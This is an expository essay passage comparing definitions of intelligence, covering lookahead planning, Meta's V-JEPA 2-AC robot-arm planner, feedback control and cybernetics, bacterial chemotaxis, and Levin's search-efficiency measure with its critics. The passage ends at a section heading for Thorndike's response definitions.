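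### Looking several moves ahead

An agent with a poor measure of distance can compensate by predicting the results of sequences of actions. With a horizon of T steps, it looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. It usually carries out only the first action and then plans again, so it can correct for anything it did not predict.

In the Sussman anomaly, looking two moves ahead is enough. No two-move sequence reaches the goal, but the best ones leave only one condition unmet, and they all begin by putting C on the table. If the agent makes that move and looks two moves ahead again, it finds the rest of the solution.

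The further ahead an agent looks, the more sequences of actions it has to consider. With b actions available at every step, there are b^T sequences of T steps. On the grid, the agent that measured straight-line distance would have to look five steps ahead to find a sequence that ended nearer the goal than it started, and with five actions there are 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step sequences. From the start of the Sussman anomaly there are 3 sequences of one move, 10 of two moves, 31 of three and 106,165 of ten.

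Most of these sequences lead to the same few arrangements. Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a program that records which ones it has examined never has to examine more than 13. But this saving depends on the number of arrangements being small, and ten blocks have almost 59 million.

Albus suggested reducing the computation by stacking planners in layers and having each search only about ten steps ahead. The top planner divides a job into about ten subtasks, a planner below it divides each subtask into ten smaller ones, and so on, down to individual movements. Three layers would cover a job of 1,000 steps. If there were two options at each step, a single search through all 1,000 steps would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. The layered version would need at most 111 searches (1 at the top, 10 in the middle and 100 at the bottom) of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences each, or fewer than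 114,000 sequences in total.

This saves an enormous amount of work, but it assumes that the lower planners do not interfere with each other. If one had to put A on B and another had to put B on C, each could produce a sensible plan that ruined the other's. Albus required planners to check their plans against those of other planners at the same level and negotiate when they conflict. Each check adds back some of the work.

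### A robot arm that plans from photographs

Puzzle blocks have a few exact positions, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and its control system may have to estimate the result from a camera image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from researchers at Meta, describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a system that runs the loop under these conditions.

An experimenter supplies the goal as a photograph of the desired final scene. A neural network, the encoder, represents any camera image as about 360,000 numbers. A second network, the predictor, serves as the world model. It predicts the representation of the next image from the current representation, the arm's position and a possible movement. A movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it opens or closes.

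The distance from the goal is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and those for the goal photograph. For a sequence of movements a₁, …, a_T this is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the predictor, s the arm's position, z the representation of the current image and z_g that of the goal photograph.

Meta's researchers had first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The predictor then needed less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. These included failed attempts and had no labels for the arm's intended task. A world model can learn from failures because it only has to learn what each movement does. *World Models* (2026), a survey, emphasises that systems in this family learn which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant rather than reconstructing every detail of the picture.

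The planner cannot check every possible movement, so it samples 800 at random, finds the ones with the smallest predicted distance, and samples again around those. It does this ten times, which takes 16 seconds, and then moves the arm. Then it takes a new picture and starts again. In one check of the predictor, reaching the goal required a movement of 10 centimetres, but the predicted distance was smallest for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. Such an error matters little because the planner makes a new plan after every movement. In three reaching tasks, the gripper came closer to its goal with every movement and ended less than 4 centimetres away.

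The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems, Octo and Cosmos. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, receives the current image and the goal image and produces a movement like the ones people made in its training data, without comparing alternatives. Cosmos is a world model that generates video, and the researchers connected it to the same kind of planner. They ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the robot-arm recordings, but reported results for Cosmos from only one.

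| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) | Cosmos (planning, second laboratory only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not reported |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% |

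The systems also differ in their encoders and in what they learned from, so the advantage of evaluation over imitation in the first two columns may partly reflect those differences. Cosmos went through the same loop as V-JEPA 2-AC, yet in the second laboratory it did worse than Octo on four of the five tasks that all three systems attempted. It was also so slow that the researchers let it sample only 80 movements at a time, and each decision still took four minutes. The results show that comparing actions can work on a real robot, but they suggest that it is of little use without a world model that is both accurate and fast.

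Small differences in the table mean little with so few trials. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though picking it up requires a grasp.

For the longer tasks, the researchers also supplied the kind of subgoals that GPS had to generate itself. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead, and the final photograph of a pick-and-place task shows the cup already in its new position. An arm that only tried to match that photograph might go straight to the destination without the cup. They therefore provided two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system worked towards the first for four movements, the second for ten and the final photograph for four.

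*V-JEPA 2* states that working without the intermediate photographs would require planning further ahead, which is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

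### Do the definitions require comparison?

Only one of three authors who discuss prediction and choice in detail comes close to requiring an agent to compare actions, although all three seem at first to define intelligence as evaluating progress toward a goal.

Albus defines intelligence in terms of actions that make success more likely, where success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. This ultimate goal comes from outside the system. For machines, designers, programmers and operators usually set it. For living things, Albus takes it to be spreading their genes.

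His design contains the whole evaluation loop, but he wanted the definition to cover much simpler systems too. It covers everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build, and from an insect to Einstein. At a minimum, a system has to sense its environment, make decisions and control its actions. Higher levels of intelligence include planning and reasoning.

Albus also allows two kinds of planner. One searches through possible actions, predicts their results and evaluates them. The other recognises a situation and retrieves a ready-made plan by a rule such as "if this case, then use that plan". He describes instinct as a library of such plans that animals inherit, and he thinks it has been enough for most species to survive. He suggests that a single module of the brain may combine both kinds of planning. At its most basic, the module follows the rule "IF it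 smells good, THEN eat it", and at its most sophisticated, it takes into account the long-range consequences of an action and all the alternatives. An animal with only the basic rule would still count as intelligent if eating what smelled good usually served its goals.

In *A Theory of Intelligences*, a preprint that first appeared in 2023, the evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2024) calls intelligence a property of all systems and places physical ones, such as minerals forming a crystal, at the bottom of the scale. He also says that gases, liquids and solids merely react according to physical laws. They don't set goals, and they cannot "actively choose among alternative paths" or check and correct their errors. This looks like the right way for an evaluation definition to separate intelligent systems from the rest, though Hochberg does not use it for that.

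His main equation makes the point precisely. He distinguishes *solving*, which deals with one part of a goal at a time, from *planning*, which considers alternative routes to the whole goal. Leaving out subscripts, the equation is

I = U(α + βA)

where I is intelligence, U measures solving, A measures planning, and α and β are positive numbers that add up to 1. A system that solves but does no planning has A = 0 and still scores αU. With U = 0.8 and α = β = 0.5, for example, it scores 0.4, and perfect planning would raise this to 0.8. Planning adds to intelligence in this equation, but a system can have some intelligence without it.

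Even the planning term, A, does not require a comparison inside the system. It measures how the route taken compares with the best possible route, and Hochberg notes that his fuller version of the term does not model how a system chooses its steps. A system that followed the best route by reflex would therefore get the maximum planning score. This makes the equation closer to a performance definition, although the surrounding text emphasizes choice.

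Hochberg compares a smart algorithm that gets the wrong answer with a dumb one that gets the right answer, perhaps by guessing on a multiple-choice test. He observes that their ranking depends on how much the examiner values the method. In a later version, *Towards a Theory of Intelligences* (2025), he adds predictive ability to the list of things physical systems lack, but still keeps them on the scale. He also argues there that people usually associate intelligence with the means of reaching a goal, since a lucky guess provides nothing that would help next time.

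In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". This extends an existing definition based on prediction alone, which had two awkward consequences. It would count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent, and it would not distinguish between two people who both predict rain when only one brings an umbrella.

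To meet the requirement to benefit, an agent must compare actions. Chen divides this requirement into the ability to come up with possible actions and the ability to assign values to states. He argues that an agent that has simulated a dozen actions can choose well only by examining the result of each. The values must be the agent's own, although they can favour somebody else, such as its family. Without this condition, Chen says, we might have to call viruses, bacteria and plants intelligent. The benefit must also follow from the prediction, so an accidental benefit doesn't count.

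So far this definition is based on evaluation, with improvement as the agent judges it replacing a smaller distance from a goal. But Chen also recognises *reactive prediction*, which an outside event triggers and which relies on fast pattern recognition, as when a person jumps out of the way of a truck. In *spontaneous prediction*, by contrast, an agent simulates actions and their consequences without waiting for a trigger. Reactive prediction produces single, inflexible decisions and probably involves no feedback. It seems to leave no time for an agent to compare a dozen actions. If jumping away from a truck counts as predicting and benefiting, the definition covers some responses that involve no comparison.

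Chen partly avoids this problem by requiring an intelligent system to have both kinds of prediction. He doubts that plants or fungi have the spontaneous kind, and he denies that widely used AI agents have it. His definition therefore requires an agent to be capable of comparison, but the agent can still perform particular actions without comparing anything.

He also presents an argument, common among people who define intelligence by prediction, that an agent unable to predict the results of its actions would in effect act at random. This is too strong, because an agent can act reliably without prediction if its designers, training or ancestry have already fitted its responses to the situation. A thermostat predicts nothing but does not act at random, and Octo reached the target position in every trial by imitating recorded movements.

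### Reflexes and practised skills

A strict evaluation definition excludes reflexes, such as an eyelid closing on a cinder, and most people would accept that. Reflexes are still useful, since an agent that took 16 seconds to choose a movement, as the robot arm did, would be too slow to avoid the truck in Chen's example.

Practised skills are a harder case for this definition. A beginner at the piano may think about which finger to use for each note, while an accomplished pianist plays the passage without thinking about fingering. If only actions chosen by comparing options are intelligent, the pianist's playing becomes less intelligent as it improves. The same would be true of a chess master who sees the right move at a glance.

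One solution is to apply the definition to agents rather than single actions. The pianist is intelligent because she can compare fingerings when she needs to, for example after injuring a finger, even though she rarely does so in a concert. Albus's design similarly runs a routine until something goes wrong, then switches to a prepared emergency response while its planner looks for a new plan. On this view, a blink is an unintelligent act by an intelligent agent, and the digger wasp would count as intelligent if it could work out a new plan when its routine failed.

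The definition could also count earlier comparisons. The pianist tried different fingerings while she was learning, and her habit preserves the result, much as the numbers on the grid preserve an earlier calculation. But instincts also result from natural selection among alternatives, and the designers of GPS compared operators before they wrote its table. If any earlier comparison counts, instincts and ready-made tables qualify too, and the definition excludes little. To exclude them, it would have to require that the agent itself had made the comparison. The pianist would then meet the definition and a wasp acting on instinct would not, even if the same kind of mechanism produced their movements at that moment.

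## Reducing the distance by feedback

The evaluation loop needs a world model, but many devices hold a quantity steady without one. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on when its thermometer reads below 19.5 and off when it reads above 20.5. In a room at 17 degrees, the heating comes on and runs until the reading passes 20.5. The room then cools until the reading drops below 19.5, and the cycle repeats.

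Engineers call this *negative feedback*. The system's output (heat) changes what the system senses next (temperature), and the system's response opposes the deviation. In *positive feedback* the response adds to the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

The thermostat's distance from its goal is the gap between the reading and 20 degrees. It reduces that gap without predicting how warm the room would be in ten minutes with the heating on or off, relying instead on its designer's knowledge that heating raises the temperature. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep cooling a cold room, because the reading never rises above 20.5 degrees, the point at which it would switch off. An agent running the evaluation loop might make the same mistake at first, but it could check its prediction against the thermometer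 and correct its model.

Feedback also works badly when reaching a goal requires first moving away from it. In winter, frost collects on the outdoor coil of a heat pump, and the pump melts it by running backwards for a few minutes, which takes heat out of the house. A controller that only reduced the present error would never do this, so manufacturers have to add a separate rule that starts the defrosting.

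### Purpose as feedback

The idea that feedback explains purpose came partly from work done during the Second World War. According to SFI Press' *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

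With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this into a classification of behaviour. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal structure. They divided behaviour in four steps, each of which splits one of the groups left by the step before:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its own output? | A self-propelled torpedo | A thrown stone |
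| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way? | A machine steering towards a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behavior was vague, but they kept the idea of purpose because voluntary action involves it. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses an end, and the muscles follow without further instruction. They denied that every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock moves in an orderly way and its designer had a purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any final state.

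"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives a more precise account of behaviour under feedback, in which the "margin of error" between an object and its goal controls what the object does. Some scientists had rejected purpose because a future state cannot cause a present movement. This account made purpose respectable again among them, because the error exists in the present and causes the next movement.

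The account fits borderline cases less well. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their own scheme has a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over too quickly for the snake's eyes to correct it. They reconcile the two by requiring only signals from the goal at some time, and the snake did see the frog before it struck. But a signal that arrives only before the movement starts is a stimulus that triggers a response and cannot correct it.

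Feedback can also increase the distance from the goal. If the light-seeking machine overshoots, it receives a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots further the other way, and its swings widen until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

In their class of predictive behaviour, the cat predicts the mouse's path but not the results of its own options, as evaluation would require. It can run to where the mouse will be, and correct its aim as the mouse turns, without considering any other way to run. Throwing a stone at a moving target is closer to evaluation, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's flight. But a thrower with enough practice might judge the right throw directly from the target's speed, without predicting the flight.

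Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the subject in 1950, in a passage that Living Control Systems reproduces in a history of feedback control. They imagined a car chasing a man along a road, trying to run him down, and asked how much it would matter to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. It would matter very little on an open road. It would matter more if the man stepped behind a wall, because a mechanism that only reduced its bearing error would drive into the wall, while a person could drive around the block.

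### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims by turning thin filaments. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes its two kinds of movement. In a *run*, it swims fairly straight for about a second on average, at roughly 20 micrometres per second. In a *tumble*, which lasts about a tenth of a second, the filaments work against each other and the cell turns to a new direction more or less at random. One cell tracked in a 1972 experiment made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, the longest lasting 3.57 seconds. Lecuit reproduces its path in *Cellular Motility*.

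When the cell swims towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, it tumbles less often, so its runs last longer. In a shallow gradient, runs in the wrong direction are about as long as usual, but the longer runs towards the attractant are enough to carry the cell up the gradient. In a simulation, 100 cells swimming for ten minutes each progressed at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, or about 8% of their swimming speed.

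To do this, the cell must detect that it is going the right way. It would have difficulty doing so by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gradient that bacteria follow easily, these concentrations differ by only one part in 10,000. At low concentrations there might be 60 molecules near each end, and that number would fluctuate randomly by about 13%, far more than the difference the cell would need to detect.

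They therefore tested whether cells compare concentrations over time. They quickly mixed a related bacterium, *Salmonella typhimurium*, from one uniform concentration of the amino acid serine into another, which took about 0.2 seconds. After mixing there was no gradient in space, so a cell that compared concentrations at its two ends would have swum normally. But after a rise in concentration, cells swam unusually smoothly, in some cases for as long as five minutes. After a fall from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently for about 12 seconds. In a blind test with 15 cases, two observers could tell every time from the swimming whether the concentration had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

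The frequent tumbling after a fall seems to conflict with Berg's finding that bad runs are no shorter than usual. But Berg also found that cells ignore gradual falls below a threshold, and he points out that cells in nature never encounter changes as abrupt as those in the mixing experiments.

Later experiments measured how far back the memory goes. Researchers fixed single cells to glass by one filament, gave them brief pulses of attractant, and recorded which way each cell turned, since one direction of rotation produces runs and the other produces tumbles. A pulse made running more likely for about a second and then less likely for about three. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis (1986)* concludes that cells give the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and respond to the difference. The two weights balance, so a constant concentration,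 high or low, has no lasting effect.

If we simplify by treating every moment within each period equally, the cell compares an average centred half a second ago with one centred two and a half seconds ago. In a straight run, the cell travels 40 micrometres between those two times, which is many times its own length. A much longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by 90 degrees within ten seconds.

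A memory of this kind needs only two chemical processes that run at different speeds. In one possible scheme, sketched by Macnab and Koshland, the attractant quickly activates an enzyme that makes a substance X and slowly activates another that destroys it. When the concentration of attractant rises, the cell at first makes X faster than it destroys it, so X accumulates and the cell keeps swimming. The actual chemistry differs in detail, but the slow process does have its own enzymes. Mutants without two of the enzymes that modify the receptors still respond to the concentration over the past second, but no longer subtract the earlier concentration.

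The amount of certain molecules at the cell's receptors governs its movement. Experiments by the biochemist Julius Adler, also reproduced by Lecuit, suggest that food is not the goal of this behaviour, although an observer would say it is. Mutants that could not metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and normal cells were not attracted to glycerol, which they can live on. Responding to the molecules at its receptors usually leads the cell to food because of how it evolved.

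### Must an evaluation definition count the bacterium?

The cell arguably evaluates. At any moment it can keep running or tumble. If the concentration has been rising, more running will probably raise it further, while a tumble points the cell in a random direction and on average gains nothing. The cell keeps running, as would an agent that predicted both outcomes and compared them.

An experiment Berg describes counts against this. He and a colleague used an enzyme to produce attractant evenly throughout a solution, so that the concentration rose at the same rate everywhere. Running would then bring a cell no more attractant than tumbling, so an agent that predicted this correctly would have had no reason to prefer either. The cells still made longer runs, whichever direction they swam.

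The measurements show the cell making one comparison, between recent and earlier concentrations, and no separate estimate of what a tumble would achieve. They therefore don't support the reply that the cell compares its options but wrongly assumes that its own swimming causes every change it senses. The cell registers the effect of a movement only after making it, and has no mechanism for picking a better direction when the result is bad.

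An evaluation definition therefore need not count the bacterium as intelligent. If we loosened the definition so that comparing any two states by their distance from the goal was enough, the thermostat would be hard to exclude, because it compares a reading with a setting. The result would amount to a feedback definition. Even a feedback definition fits the bacterium a little awkwardly, because the bacterium has no target concentration. It senses only whether conditions are improving, not how far it is from the best spot.

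Some bacteria that crawl over surfaces are closer to the line between responding to stimuli and evaluating progress toward a goal. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that they compare concentrations along the length of their bodies, so they can detect which direction is better before moving. They are still measuring present conditions, but over a distance of one body length, measuring what is ahead is almost the same as predicting where a move will lead.

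### Navigation in any space

The biologists who have done most to treat feedback as intelligence apply the idea to more than movement. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) proposes that all cognitive systems share competence at navigating some space of states. This can be ordinary space, a *transcriptional space*, in which each position is a pattern of gene activity, or a *morphospace*, in which each position is a possible body shape.

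*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez, Fields, Levin and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a position in a space, and a system as competent to the degree that it can reach the goal from various starting points by reducing its distance from it. For example, a salamander regrows a normal limb wherever a surgeon cuts it, and tadpoles whose facial organs start in the wrong places still develop largely normal frog faces. The paper connects this account of competence to the definition credited to James.

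This is a feedback definition. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, an earlier statement of Levin's framework, adds a scale of intelligence based on how well a system avoids getting stuck in places that are only locally best. Its example is a dog that must move away from its goal to get round a fence. Foresight helps a system do this, although a system might also escape by moving at random, as James's frog may have done.

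Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a lost head, provide some evidence that biologists don't supply all these goals themselves. Researchers used a drug to change the pattern of electrical voltages across the worms' tissues. The worms kept one head and looked normal, but when the researchers cut them, they regrew as two-headed worms, and did so again in later rounds of cutting. The altered pattern matched the body the worm would build after an injury rather than the body it had, much as a thermostat's dial shows the temperature the room will reach. If experimenters can find a setting, change it and get a new end state, the goal is in the system to the same extent that a thermostat's goal is in the thermostat.

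### Search efficiency

A definition that covers salamander limbs and bacteria needs some way to compare them. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure intelligence by how much better a system searches than chance would. They describe a problem by five things: the possible states, the operations that change them, the constraints that rule some operations out, an evaluation of how good each state is, and a horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the system looks. The *search efficiency* is then

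K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching a goal state by a random walk and τ_agent is the expected cost for the system. The cost can be time, energy or a number of steps. A K of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional unit means ten times better.

In the grid with the wall, an agent that follows path distance gets from (2,3) to (4,3) in 6 steps. An agent that picks each of its five actions with equal probability, including staying put and pushing against walls, takes about 133 steps on average, so the first agent's K is log₁₀(133/6), or about 1.3. If the random agent always has to move to another square, it takes only about 73 steps and K falls to about 1.1. The agent that follows straight-line distance never arrives, so its step count is treated as infinite and its K is minus infinity, far below chance.

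That last score depends on the goal. Suppose the straight-line agent starts at (1,3) and an observer takes its goal to be (2,3). It gets there in one step, faster than a random walk, so its K is now positive even though its policy has not changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept this and say that K has a value only relative to a specified problem.

#### The amoeba

Their smaller example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. They assume it must travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They estimate the time for a random walk by dividing the square of the distance by a measured coefficient of random movement, D, of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They assume the real cell takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster and K lies between 2.18 and 2.30.

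They note that another common formula halves the random time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00, and they regard this as a sign that the measure is robust. Other assumptions, such as the cells' speed, affect K more. Travelling 100 micrometres in a hundred seconds requires a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but biologists more often report speeds of around 10 micrometres a minute for these cells. At that speed the journey takes ten minutes and K is about 1.4 or 1.5.

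The random baseline, the distance squared divided by 2D, is the average time a random walker on a line takes to get 100 micrometres from its start in *either* direction. Finding a particular patch takes longer, and how much longer depends on the size of the dish. Suppose the patch has a radius of 10 micrometres and lies at the centre of a round dish with a radius of 1 millimetre, and the cell starts 100 micrometres from the centre. A random walker then needs about 23 days on average to reach the patch, and K is about 4.3. In a dish ten times as wide, K is about 6.3, even though the amoeba's behaviour is the same.

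K also grows with the length of the journey. The time for a steady crawl is proportional to the distance, while the formula for a random walk gives a time proportional to the distance squared. If the gradient were long enough, a journey of 1 millimetre instead of 100 micrometres would raise the amoeba's K by 1. The review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* puts the coefficient of random movement for *E. coli* at about 500 square micrometres per second. With the drift speed from Berg's simulation, the formula makes the bacterium about 3 times faster than a random walk over 1 millimetre and about 34 times faster over 1 centimetre. In these cases K does not correct for the difficulty of the task, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say it does so automatically.

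#### The flatworm

The larger example is planarians kept in water with barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes. In a 2019 experiment, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had new heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water, they had lost this tolerance. Levin's group finds the adaptation remarkable because planarians are unlikely to have encountered barium in the wild, and so would not have evolved a specific response to it.

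In the new heads, about 2,700 gene transcripts, or 1.98% of those examined, had higher or lower activity than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours, and calculate that trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. Trying every combination would therefore take about 10²¹ times as long, so K is about 21.

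Chis-Ciure and Levin call this extremely conservative, because the worm might have had to search far more than 2,700 genes. But the number ten is a supposition, and almost everything depends on it. If we keep their other assumptions and change only that number, we get:

| Genes that must change | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

Although the observed facts are the same in every row, the worm is barely better than chance with two genes and more than 10⁴³ times better than chance with twenty.

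The result also depends on two other assumptions. The model assumes that only one combination works, but if a million would work, K falls by 6. The figure of 2,700 may also be too high. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* points out that the 2019 experiment did not control for genes that change whenever a worm regrows tissue, with or without barium. If only a tenth of the 2,700 were a response to barium, K would be about 11.

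In the random search, partial success doesn't count, so a combination with nine of the ten right changes is a failure. If each right change helped a little and cells kept the changes that helped, they could test the 2,700 genes one at a time, and 100,000 cells could test them all in one round. Hartl and colleagues argue that the worm did not have enough time for trial and error and must have used some heuristic. That is probably right if they mean blind trials of whole combinations. But a cell that sensed a disturbed ion balance and adjusted its channels until the balance improved would also be using a heuristic, and it would work by feedback, like a thermostat. The newer study found less activity in genes for transporting chloride and calcium, which would probably reduce the imbalance. This is compatible with such a mechanism but does not establish it.

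We cannot use K to decide between these possibilities, because it depends only on how soon the goal is reached. The horizon doesn't help either. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as the system's predictive depth, and put it at about 1 step for the amoeba and 22,000 for the worm, but they get both numbers from delays. The first is based on the time a chemical takes to diffuse across the cell, and the second on a stage of the stem cells' division cycle that lasts about six hours. A thermostat with a slow thermometer also has a long delay, but we would not say that it plans further ahead than one with a fast thermometer.

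### The critics and the replies

The philosopher Fred Adams, whose objections Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise, thinks that biologists who find learning, memory and decisions in cells are using these words in a looser sense than usual. Genuine cognition, he argues, needs internal states that represent things, that represent them under one aspect and not another, and that can be false. (A person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, though both are Venus.)

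Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with the example of the two-headed worms. The voltage pattern stands for something absent, the body that the worm would build if it were cut, and they add that tissues can misread such patterns and grow the wrong thing. This is a good answer to anyone who says that cells only react to what is in front of them, but a weaker answer to Adams. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 also stands for something absent, but it is not mistaken about the room. The worm's pattern looks more like a setting than a belief, and a target can be unmet without being false. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that K does not amount to cognition in Adams's demanding sense.

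The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to applying terms for cognitive functions freely across different branches of life. She argues that a function evolved together with the body parts that perform it, so we cannot separate "memory" from its history in animals with brains and attribute it to a flatworm's skin. Part of the reply is that the terms are hypotheses about which tools will work on a system, and successful experiments justify them. The other part is that the constraints, costs and time limits in each model are measured on the organism itself, which ties K to the particular body.

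The second part is somewhat convincing. Anyone who calculates K has to write down the assumptions, so others can check what happens when ten genes become two. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model". But comparing species would require baselines built in the same way, and these two differ. The amoeba's is a random walker that moves through space at a measured rate, while the worm's picks combinations at random. K values of 2 for the amoeba and 21 for the flatworm therefore do not show that the flatworm is more intelligent.

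### Kinds of agency

Feedback does not have to be the whole of intelligence to be its foundation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), takes feedback control as the common plan of every agent. An agent has a goal, perceives how things are, and acts to remove the mismatch. He then orders agents by what evolution added to this plan:

- *Goal-directed agents*, for which lizards are his living example, decide whether or not to act and can hold an action back.
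- *Intentional agents*, such as squirrels, have a further level of control that lets them imagine several actions and their likely results before choosing one.
- *Rational agents*, such as chimpanzees, also monitor their own decisions and have some grasp of why things happen and why others act.
- *Socially normative agents*, that is, humans, form joint goals with others and hold themselves to shared standards.

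Tomasello does not count the simplest animals, such as nematode worms, as agents in his sense, so he would not agree with Fields and Levin about cells. In his ordering, the dividing line for an evaluation definition would fall between lizards, which reduce a mismatch, and squirrels, which compare ways of reducing it. In his account, the second ability builds on the first, so a squirrel still needs feedback to carry out the leap it has chosen.

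### Does a thermostat have a goal?

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, reach and speed of movement. A thermostat achieves its goal, if it has one, and its computation consists of comparing a temperature reading with two thresholds. By this definition, it would seem to have very little intelligence.

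In his 1979 essay *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold. He considered such a description legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For a thermostat, the description is legitimate but not very useful, because the physical explanation is just as short.

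For Sutton, whether a system has a goal depends on whether it is useful to describe it as having one. In his commentary on McCarthy's definition, a system seeks goals to the extent that people understand it better through its outcomes than its mechanism. That is why his householder and repairer can disagree about whether the same thermostat has a goal without either being wrong. Dennett held a similar view. We take what he called the *intentional stance* when we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He thought that a system for which this works reliably has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Chis-Ciure and Levin appeal to Dennett when they say that observers can legitimately describe the same events in different ways.

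Describing a thermostat as having a goal is convenient, but a repairer who opens it can explain it without one. This is true only of simple devices. Even the programmer who wrote every line of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves by tracing the code, and does much better by assuming that it wants to win.

Whether a system compares its possible actions is less a matter of viewpoint than whether it wants something. The householder and the repairer may never agree on whether the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but neither will find a part of it that estimates the temperature each switch position would produce. Some newer heating controllers do compare actions. They use a model of how quickly the house gains and loses heat to test several heating schedules, then run the cheapest one that keeps the rooms warm enough.

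## Intelligence as responses to stimuli

Under response definitions, intelligence depends only on whether a system's responses suit the situation, whatever produces them. An observer can therefore describe an animal or a person without mentioning a goal, just as a repairer can describe a thermostat.

The best-known example is Thorndike's definition of intellect in the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement* as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". He meant this to include planning. He wrote that hoeing corn is easy to tell apart from studying botany but that many activities fall in between, and he thought it unwise to draw a sharp line between responses to what a person senses and responses involved in planning. He called the power to respond well to ideas and abstract qualities the "more intellectual variety of intellect". His definition therefore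 covers both people who plan well and people who respond well without planning.

Thorndike also doubted that a single ability lay behind all good responses. He noted that the child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles. He judged the value of a test score by how well it predicted success at other intellectual tasks.

### Connections between situations and responses

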